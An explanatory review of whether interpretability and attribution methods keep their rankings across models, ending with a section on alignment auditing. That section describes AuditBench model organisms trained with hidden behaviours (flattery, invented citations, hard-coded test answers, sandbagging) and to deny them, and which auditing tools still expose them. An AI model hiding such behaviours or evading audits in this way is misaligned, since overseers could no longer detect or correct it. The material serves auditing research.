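A group has several representations, and the algorithm can use different ones. The simplest one for reorderings assigns 1 to those made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. It only separates even answers from odd ones, so the network needs another representation to identify the exact answer.

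Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in all the networks they examined, which covered seven groups, two architectures and four seeds each. But the networks differed in which representations they learned. Across 50 seeds for the group of 120 reorderings, they most often learned two representations, though some learned more. This supports weak universality and contradicts the strong version. Whether the networks use the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of description, since they share an algorithm but not the features they use to run it.

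### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) argues that even the algorithm can differ between models. Its networks learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 6 + 10 = 4 on a dial numbered 0 to 11.

Both algorithms place each number on a circle, 30 degrees apart in this example. The clock algorithm adds the two angles. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and works out which line through the centre it lies on. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line. Four pairs that add up to 4 illustrate the difference:

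| Pair | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 120° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 120° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 6 + 10 | 480°, or 120° | 240° | 0.50 |
| 5 + 11 | 480°, or 120° | none | 0 |

Directions of 60° and 240° lie on the same line, so the pizza algorithm can identify the first three sums. It fails on 5 + 11 because the two numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although their sum is 8.

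The score for a candidate answer $c$ reflects this weakness. With an angle of $w$ between neighbouring numbers,

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the centre. Real networks compensate for it by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

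Changing how much a network relied on attention could change which of the two algorithms it used. Networks tended to use the pizza algorithm when they relied little on attention and the clock algorithm when they relied on it more. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched to the clock. Networks of both kinds could answer every test question correctly, so accuracy could not be used to tell them apart.

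Two replies from 2025 dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes both kinds of network as running an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together identify any number from 0 to 11. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together identify one.

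Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, analysed Zhong and colleagues' published networks and hundreds of new ones. They examined all the neurons that share a frequency, meaning that they use the same circle, as a group rather than individually. In both the clock network and the pizza network, the neurons' inputs formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm would produce, rather than the ring expected from the clock algorithm.

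Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The distance between the distributions of these pairs was about 0.02 for clock and pizza networks, but about 0.10 or more between either of them and a simpler network that adds the two inputs without attention. They conclude that the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally, and that the supposed counterexample to universality fails.

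The replies seem right that the two networks are much more alike inside than Zhong and colleagues thought, though their outputs may still differ in degree. Zhong and colleagues measured how independent the right answer's score was of the distance between the two inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they got 0.17 for the pizza network and 0.85 for the clock network. The broader claim of universality also depends on what counts as the same solution. In the replies' experiments, another architecture learned a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two as the same kind of solution because the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut-shaped surface.

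*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular structure a robust regularity in studies of modular addition. But only 34% of the successful one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for a circular arrangement, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion was strict, so many of the remaining networks may have been nearly circular. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks to be analyzed later.

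### Why a shared mechanism doesn't settle the ranking

A ranking can change with the metric alone, even when the mechanism is identical. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training data for an SAE, sampling activations at random and picking activations far apart from each other. On the same layer of Gemma-2 2B, random sampling gave better reconstruction and results on SCR and RAVEL, but picking activations far apart gave better scores for automated interpretation at every budget they tried.

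The same happened with circuit methods in GPT-2 Small when Seth and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of counterfactual activations, although the model and its IOI mechanism did not change.

Comparing methods in two models known to share a mechanism would be more informative, but nobody seems to have done this. The group-operation networks would suit such a test because they are small enough for exact patching, researchers understand their algorithm, and they are easy to train from many seeds. If EAP-IG beat EAP in networks that learned one set of representations but not in networks that learned another, that would show that a shared algorithm is not enough to keep the ranking stable.

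A shared mechanism isn't necessary for a stable ranking either. Convolutional networks have no attention heads, so they can't match a vision transformer component by component. Yet in Klein and colleagues' averaged results, attribution methods ranked in a broadly similar order on both architectures, and the same method came first. A bad method can also rank last across models that have nothing in common. For example, one that chose edges at random would rank below EAP-IG in almost any model.

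## Why would a method's advantage depend on the model?

A method's advantage can depend on the model because each method uses an approximation that is less accurate in some models than in others. Gradient methods rely on the output changing at a steady rate, and patching one component at a time relies on the others not compensating. The ranking can also change with how researchers set up the comparison. Several theorems show that no explanation method can be best for every possible function, but they do not rule out a stable ranking of methods across the models that people train.

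### Saturation and the lead of integrated gradients

Attribution patching estimates a patch's effect from the slope at the activation's starting value. Suppose a head's activation $a$ affects the output as $\min(a, 1)$, which rises until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. Above 1, the head is saturated. The table compares the actual drop in output when patching lowers $a$ to 0 with the estimates from two gradient methods.

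| Starting value of $a$ | True fall | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, as in the earlier example of integrated gradients, two of the five points lie on the rising part. In the last row, even the lowest point (1.2) lies on the flat part. Integrated gradients therefore does better only at moderate saturation. The two methods tie if the head is unsaturated. They also tie, with both badly wrong, if the head is so saturated that all five points miss the rising part.

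The size of the lead varies in real models too. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares several estimates with exact patching of single components. Its error measure covers the five components with the largest true effects and is a percentage of the range of true effects. The errors on IOI were:

| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-410M | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 18.07 | 22.34 | 16.53 | 14.80 |
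| Curvature correction, one step | 12.00 | 47.48 | 9.07 | 5.69 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 3.30 | 17.26 | 6.63 | 3.16 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 2.97 | 18.03 | 6.58 | 2.94 |

The four methods rank in the same order in GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction falls from third place to last. The top two methods also swap places, but their scores are so close that this means little. Integrated gradients beat attribution patching in all nine combinations of model and task in which both ran, but the reduction in error ranged from 7% to 82%.

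The curvature correction accounts for how fast the slope itself changes. It adds half the curvature times the square of the change in activation. To see how this can backfire, take an output of $a/(1+a)$ and start at $a = 0$, where the slope is 1 and the curvature is −2:

| Change in $a$ | True effect | Slope only | Slope and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

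The correction helps with the small change, but with the large one it gives an estimate that is further off and has the wrong sign. The paper gives a similar explanation for Pythia-410M, where patching on IOI moves the activations too far for a single step. Dividing the change into five steps mostly solves the problem.

Such failures are hard to predict from a component's design. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Most of the error comes from the layers after the component, so different methods can work best on two models with the same type of neuron.

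Attention can saturate as well. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that this makes attribution patching miss important components in Pythia-12B. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and one scores 6 points higher than the other, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If patching removes the difference, the weight falls by 0.498, to 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.015. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. This should help most in models whose heads attend very sharply.

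They also describe a problem with effects that nearly cancel. If a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its total effect is 0.1. A gradient method that overestimates the reduction by 10% gets 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

A few components can account for most of a gradient method's error. In a GPT-2 example, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* traces 80% of the error to four components. Each component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so adding prompts would reduce sampling noise but not this error. A gradient method's rank in a given model could therefore depend on whether a few important components are saturated.

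### When components back each other up

Exact patching has no gradient error, but it can still do worse than a gradient method if components back each other up. Suppose the logit difference is

$$m = 2\min(1, A + B) + 0.5\,C$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the activations of three heads, each 1 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual. Heads A and B are redundant, since either one supplies the full 2. The model also has hundreds of heads that do not affect $m$. The methods give these scores:

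| Method | A | B | C | Any other head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all heads blended together | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

The last method resembles EAP-IG-inputs, which changes all activations together. When the blend contains 20% or 40% of the original, $A + B$ is below 1 and both heads matter. Exact patching never reaches that state because it leaves one of the two heads fully active.

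If a circuit is limited to two heads, the blended method selects A and B, giving a faithfulness of 2/2.5, or 0.8. Exact patching selects C and one of the hundreds of heads tied at zero, so its faithfulness is most likely 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. In a model without redundancy, where $m = A + B + 0.5C$, all three methods would select A and B.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a redundant pair like this an OR gate. If both heads are necessary, they form an AND gate. Restoring one component at a time misses AND gates, just as damaging one at a time misses OR gates. So which approach works better should depend on how many gates of each type a model uses for the task.

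The search procedure also matters. When heads A and B can do the same job, ACDC removes A because B still works, then keeps B because nothing is left to replace it. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and which head ACDC keeps depends on the search order. Edge pruning also tends to find only one of the two.

Chen and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2 Small when they extracted 30 circuits per method with different random seeds. They compared the usual search by damage with one that also used restoration. With restoration added, two 5,000-edge circuits for IOI differed on average by about 510 fewer edges for edge pruning, 127 fewer for ACDC and 15 fewer for EAP. Faithfulness hardly changed, so ranking by faithfulness would not favor the more complete circuits. They did not test other models, which may have more or fewer OR gates.

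Backup in real models is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) replaced the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and measured how much the rest of the model compensated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair in later layers across model families and sizes. The amount varied widely between heads and between tokens for the same head, and replacing a head's output sometimes improved the prediction.

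Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing the logits, a model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the remaining activations end up slightly larger. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if rescaling then adds 2%, the logit is 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Setting a head's output to zero can cause especially strong rescaling, so the choice of what replaces the output may also affect how methods rank.

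Other self-repair depends on specific heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines what happens on IOI when the heads that copy the right name are removed from GPT-2 Small. Backup heads attend more to that name and promote it, while negative heads attend less to it and suppress it less. Merullo and colleagues found that the one active negative head in GPT-2 Medium suppresses the repeated name instead, so repair through negative heads probably works differently in that model.

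Rushing and Nanda do not think self-repair undermines circuit discovery in general. A few components matter so much more than the rest that they can still be detected after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out, so self-repair should mainly affect comparisons between methods that already agree on the most important components.

Redundancy may be one reason exact patching ranked first in GPT-2 but ninth in Qwen. However, GPT-2 Small also has backup heads for IOI, so redundancy explains the difference only if Qwen has more of it or a kind that harms patching more. Researchers could test this by removing heads one at a time and in pairs in both models.

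### Differences in the set-up

Sometimes the order changes because the comparison differs between models, and tokenization is one cause. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the Greater-Than task requires replacing a two-digit number that is a single token. Gemma splits such numbers into digits, so replacing the first token of 42 with the first token of 17 gives 12 instead of 17. Most methods therefore have no Greater-Than score for Gemma. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem on IOI by using only names that are a single token in every model they test.

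When a model represents a concept weakly, a real difference between methods can be too small to detect reliably, which may be why Matryoshka SAEs lost their SCR lead in Pythia-160M. Suppose one method removes 90% of a concept's influence on a classifier and another removes 60%. If the concept accounts for 20 percentage points of accuracy, the methods differ by 6 points. If it accounts for 2 points, they differ by 0.6, and noise could easily reverse the order. Dividing by the concept's total influence doesn't help, because it magnifies the noise as much as the difference.

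Larger models are often tested with fewer prompts and against fewer competing methods. *When Attribution Patching Lies* uses 280 IOI prompts for Pythia-410M but 50 for Llama-3.1 8B, which would make the sampling error about 2.4 times as large in Llama if prompts varied equally in both models. This probably matters little here, since the average error reductions settled after 10 to 15 prompts. The missing competitors matter more. The five-step correction ranked first in Llama, but its closest competitor, integrated gradients for each head, was left out because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

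Tuning can make a method look better by chance. Suppose a method has five equally good settings, and each validation score has a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the five scores is, on average, 0.058 better than a single score, so the tuned method would seem to beat an equally good method with only one setting. This apparent advantage disappears on new data. Mueller and colleagues provide separate data for tuning and testing, and their private IOI test set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. A real benefit of tuning remains on separate test data, so a method tuned for GPT-2 may need different settings in Gemma before its rank there is a fair measure of its quality.

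### No method is best for every function

Theorems about input attribution explain why no method can be best in every case. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all fit a simple model, such as a straight line, to a network's behaviour around one input. The methods differ in the region they cover and in how they measure the fit. For example, plain gradients cover a tiny area around the input, while integrated gradients cover the path to it from a blank input.

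Let $f$ be the network, $\mathcal{G}$ the set of simple models and $\ell$ the error. The smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve is

$$d = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_x \ell(f, g, x)$$

Their "no free lunch" theorem states that, however well an explanation fits in one region, its error reaches at least $d$ in some other region. Even the best simple model has an error of $d$ at some input, so any other simple model used as an explanation must have an error at least that large at some input, and it fails in a region around that input.

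The function $\min(a, 1)$ between 0 and 2 is an example. A flat line at 1 matches it exactly near $a = 2$ but is off by 1 at $a = 0$. The best line is $0.25 + 0.5a$, which is never off by more than 0.25, so $d$ is 0.25. If the function were a straight line, $d$ would be 0 and the theorem would impose no limit.

Han and colleagues also tested how well the methods identify unimportant features in a network that predicts life expectancy. When they set those features to zero, five methods did best, including integrated gradients and occlusion. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best. The ranking therefore depended on the type of change, but they report consistent results across two datasets and several models.

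*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, have both properties.

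Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct answer when the output would fall and when it would rise, each for the worst-case model. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem requires that the set of possible models be rich enough, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

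Two functions of one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, show why. The first is $f(a) = a$. The second rises from 0 to 1.5 at $a = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $a = 1$. Both go from 0 to 1 overall, so integrated gradients gives the feature an attribution of 1 in each case. But raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first function's output and, if the second keeps falling, decreases the second's. The plain gradient distinguishes the two functions because it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

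This example is less of a problem for circuit discovery, because patching measures the effect of replacing an activation with another value. If $a$ is an activation and patching changes it from 1 to 0, both outputs fall by 1, so the integrated-gradients answer is correct. The theorem therefore isn't a reason to prefer EAP to EAP-IG.

In experiments on eight datasets, Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. They suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler. If so, this is another case where a method's advantage depends on the model.

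*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) likewise concludes that common local explanations are uninformative without sufficiently strong assumptions about the function. Such assumptions may hold for trained models, because the theorems cover every function in a broad class and training produces only some of them. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that structure from the data or the learning algorithm could help in practice. In the first table of this section, integrated gradients tie with attribution patching when the head starts at 0.8 or 6. If the important heads in all trained models started between 1 and 5, integrated gradients would always win on those models, even though they do not win on every possible function. The theorems rule out a method that wins on every function, but the ranking could still be stable across real models, so the nine wins for integrated gradients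 in nine comparisons are compatible with them.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about rankings of features, not rankings of methods. It shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. If income and debt ratio carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely mostly on income and the next mostly on debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both runs has to change between them, so it is not stable. They also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart recordings, found a correlation of only 0.52 between attribution maps from networks that differed in their random seed.

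Both results concern how an explanation ranks features. Integrated gradients could highlight income in one model and debt ratio in another and still be the most faithful method for both. A similar impossibility result for rankings of methods would require pairs of models for which the true order of the methods is reversed, and the theorem does not show that such pairs exist.

### Merging many models into one ranking

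Benchmarks often deal with disagreement between settings by averaging ranks, but the merged order can then depend on which other methods are in the list. Suppose A beats B in two of three models, and someone adds two more methods, C and D:

| | A and B only | With C and D added |
|---|---|---|
| Order in model 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Order in model 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Order in model 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
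| Average rank of A | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average rank of B | 1.67 | 1.67 |

B now leads, although no score for A or B has changed. This could not happen if A beat B in all three models, because A's average rank would then always be better than B's.

*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) reports a related trade-off in benchmarks that rank AI models across many tasks. The more the rankings differed between tasks, the more the combined ranking shifted after irrelevant changes. For interpretability methods, a benchmark of similar models would probably produce a steadier ranking than a varied one, but it would be a poorer guide to unfamiliar models. Averaging scores instead of ranks prevents the reversal in the table, but it gives more weight to models in which the scores are far apart. Publishing the ranking for each model alongside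 the average would show whether a method leads in every model or only in a few.

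## Do auditing tools keep their order when models are trained differently?

The ranking of auditing tools changes with how the audited models were trained. On the largest benchmark, a black-box tool has the best average score, but on the models that are hardest to audit, its lead nearly disappears and no tool clearly beats ordinary conversation. White-box tools help on the easiest models but seem to make results slightly worse on average on the harder ones.

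### Why auditors practise on model organisms

In an alignment audit of a real model, nobody knows in advance what hidden behaviours or goals the model has, so an auditor who finds none can't tell whether the model is safe or the tools are weak. Researchers can avoid this problem by using model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a known behaviour or goal. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden misaligned objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Three of the teams identified the objective.

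People can play such a game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare a dozen tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh as often as needed with a different tool each time.

### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways, training half of the models on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers observed it.

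Sheshadri and colleagues then trained both the document-trained and the transcript-trained models not to admit the behaviour, using a milder and a stronger method, which gives four groups of 14 models. Without this training, many audits would be too easy. In the benchmark's first release, they reported that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before it, and transcript-trained models on about 9%. The stronger method reduced both figures to about 2% or less.

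The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It can always chat with the model under investigation. That is all it can do in the first of the 13 configurations, and each of the other 12 adds one tool:

- Four are black-box tools. Prefilling fixes the opening words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue a raw text with no chat format. Petri puts the model through scripted scenarios and gives the agent summaries of the most suspicious conversations.
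- Three are "scaffolded" versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion. A second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent gets all the results at once.
- Five are white-box tools. Two use steering vectors, one for honesty and one based on prefilled confessions. The others show the agent the active SAE features, the words that a middle layer favours (the logit lens), or descriptions of the activations by another model trained for that purpose (an activation oracle).

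At the end of a run, the agent names ten candidate behaviours, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the real one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each configuration 16 times on each model.

### How the results differ between groups

Over the whole benchmark, the agent succeeds in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, scaffolded text completion. The model's training makes a bigger difference than the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeds in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger version.

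White-box tools raise success from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, but this gain does not carry over to the others. The table shows their average difference from chat alone, in percentage points:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confession | Stronger training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From transcripts | about 0 | −3.8 |

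In the easiest group, the white-box tools' scores also varied widely around their average. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four must have averaged about 51%.

Scaffolded text completion has a similar problem. Its average gain over chat alone is 22.5 points across all four groups, but no tool gains more than 2.1 points in the hardest group, so it must gain at least 29 points on average in the other three. It does particularly well on document-trained models, probably because continuing a raw text is close to what those models did in training. They were trained on thousands of reports about their own behaviour, so they may continue the text with another such report.

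Sheshadri and colleagues do not give a rank correlation between the groups, but the order does change. Chat alone does worse than most tools in the easiest group but better than nine of the 12 tools in the hardest.

The hardest group is better described as a near-tie than as a reversed ranking, because the scores are too noisy to conclude that these nine tools make the agent worse. Each score in a group comes from 224 runs (16 on each of 14 models). At a success rate of around 22%, chance differences between runs could give the gap between two configurations a standard error of up to 4 points. All 12 tools are also compared with the same chat-only score, so a little luck in the chat-only runs would push many tools below it together. If all 13 configurations were equally good, chat alone would finish in the top four 31% of the time.

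The change in the white-box tools is more convincing. Among document-trained models, they go from 6.7 points above chat alone to 3.5 points below it when only the training against confession changes. That 10.2-point drop is about twice the largest standard error that random variation between runs could produce.

Tuning may account for part of the white-box tools' loss on models with stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models, all from the two groups with milder training, and used those models to choose settings such as the strength of the steering vectors and the filter for SAE features. Those settings may not suit the other two groups. Retuning the white-box tools on a few models with the stronger training would show how much of the loss comes from the settings.

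A flaw in the model organisms could also affect a ranking. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of the models with stronger training sometimes continued past their answer and invented a reply from the user. This happened because of a data bug that put a user's message in place of the assistant's in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The success rates and comparisons above are from the corrected version.

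### The best tool also depends on the behaviour

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when a user discusses specific laws. In the easiest group, the agent finds it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The SAE features that activate concern AI governance and criticism of government, which leads the agent to ask about AI policy.

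None of the white-box tools help with another behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent finds the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the milder training. When the model writes the user's messages, it invents users who mention that they work at Anthropic, so the agent tests how the model treats staff of different AI companies.

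Petri and chat alone have similar average scores, but Petri finds different behaviours. It is better at finding those that develop over a long conversation, such as growing steadily more enthusiastic, so a benchmark with more behaviours of that kind would rank it higher. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would therefore do better with several dissimilar tools than with only the one with the best average.

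### When the agent doesn't use the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by running each one on a fixed set of prompts and having a language model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but barely helped the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the agent often ignores a tool. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion is available, the agent never calls it. The agent with the plain version succeeds in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably reveals in document-trained models. Both versions use the same basic technique, so their difference in rank mostly reflects how much work the tool does for the agent.

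How often an agent calls each tool can reverse their ranking. Suppose tool A reveals the behaviour in 90% of the runs in which the agent calls it, and tool B in 50%. If the agent calls A in a third of its runs and B in all of them, A succeeds in 30% of runs and B in 50%. A researcher who tested the tools without an agent would have recommended A.

A tool can also mislead the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries question the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them ask about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raise. Models under honesty steering often admit to faults they don't have, which the agent then investigates. In the easiest group, Petri scored 5 points below chat alone, and honesty steering lowered the score by 11 points.

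Agents may guess wrong even when they have good evidence. One model passes impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into its code. The SAE features on this model clearly refer to competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't discover the hard-coded answers. Agents can also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described the model that grows more and more enthusiastic quite accurately, but agents mistook its behaviour for flattery.

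AuditBench therefore ranks tools for one particular agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable. If so, the plain tools and the SAE features would probably improve the most, because the current agent fails to use much of the information they provide. Rerunning the benchmark with a much stronger agent would be a fairly easy way to test this.

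### Other base models and newer tools

The benchmark's main results all come from one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the hidden behaviours into Qwen 3 14B and confirmed that the resulting models showed the behaviours and rarely confessed to them. They did not report audits of these models with the 13 configurations, so it is unknown whether the tools would keep their order in another model family.

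A tool from April 2026 gives some reason to doubt that the order holds. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of models from the same base, each with a known behaviour. They then trained one small add-on that makes all of these models describe their own behaviour. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new model from that base and ask the model what it has learned.

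With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But Shenoy and colleagues tested it on the models from before the data correction. On the corrected models, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead could be smaller than it looks. Someone would have to rerun the adapter on the corrected models to settle this.

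An adapter works only for the base model it was made for, and making one takes a lot of training. The Qwen3-14B version transferred poorly, getting 64.4% of reports right on new behaviours of the kinds it had trained on but only about 10% on AuditBench models. The Llama 3.3 70B version averaged 40.5% on one subset of AuditBench, or 25.6% if the training set included harmless role-play. Nobody seems to have run the competing tools on the same Qwen models, so the adapter might still come first there. But its large lead over silence in Llama is a poor guide to how useful it would be in a smaller model.

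The scoring rule may also favour the adapter, which tends to report behaviours from its training data that the new model doesn't have. For example, it reported some form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 15.8% of its answers on AuditBench models that don't sandbag. AuditBench does not penalise such errors, since the agent has ten guesses and needs only one to be right. Allowing a single guess, or including models with no hidden behaviour, could produce a different order. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a test of Anthropic's own audit process. The auditors flagged neither and caught all three saboteurs, but the test assessed the process as a whole and did not rank tools.

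In an earlier auditing game, ten detection methods could not reliably identify models that were sandbagging (hiding their abilities). The adapter did provide some signal on two of those models. It reported sandbagging in 33.0% of its answers, about twice the false-alarm rate, but did not describe the specific behaviour correctly.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how quickly a model learns a behaviour when they fine-tune only a small share of its parameters on blatant examples. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster than one that doesn't.

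They first tried this on five model organisms built on Qwen3-8B, which misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers. Ten attacks that used prefilling or had the model play someone other than an assistant exposed the behaviour no more often in the organisms than in matching models without it. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters distinguished all five organisms from their matching models. Fine-tuning also distinguished seven of AuditBench's Qwen3-14B models from the original Qwen, most clearly when it changed 10% to 20% of the trainable parameters.

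These seven were chosen because they show their behaviour clearly, and the method can test only for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, whereas AuditBench's agent has to form that suspicion itself. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit, so it can't be ranked yet.

### Tools for extracting secrets

Prefilling did much better in an earlier test with a different kind of organism. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, one follows an encoded instruction in its prompt, and one assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man). A small language model then had to guess the secret using one tool.

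When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling the answer and sampling the user's message both led to success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. White-box tools also improved on the auditor's unaided guesses for these two secrets, but by less. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, so we can't infer much about the order of the tools from that model.

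Cywiński and colleagues give a plausible reason for the weaker white-box results. A model can refuse to answer a direct question without processing the secret at all, so its activations contain no trace of the secret for the tools to find. Ordinary questions, such as a request for a hint, require the model to use the secret, and white-box tools helped in most of those cases. A tool's rank can therefore depend on whether the auditor reads the activations while the model is refusing or while it is using the secret.

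This might also explain the decline of white-box tools in AuditBench. Its SAE, logit lens and oracle tools read activations from 50 general questions meant to probe for hidden behaviour. A model trained more strongly not to confess may answer these without activating anything related to its hidden behaviour. Reading activations on prompts that trigger the behaviour would test this, although an auditor in a real investigation wouldn't know which prompts those are.

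Results also depend on how much the auditor knows beforehand. In the gender experiment, the auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between two answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar Gemma model without giving this hint. It compared two methods for finding differences between two models' answers to 1,000 ordinary user prompts. One method uses a language model to list and group the differences, and the other uses an SAE on a separate "reader" model to find features that are more common in one set of answers. Neither method found the gender assumption, because the model hardly ever showed it on those prompts.

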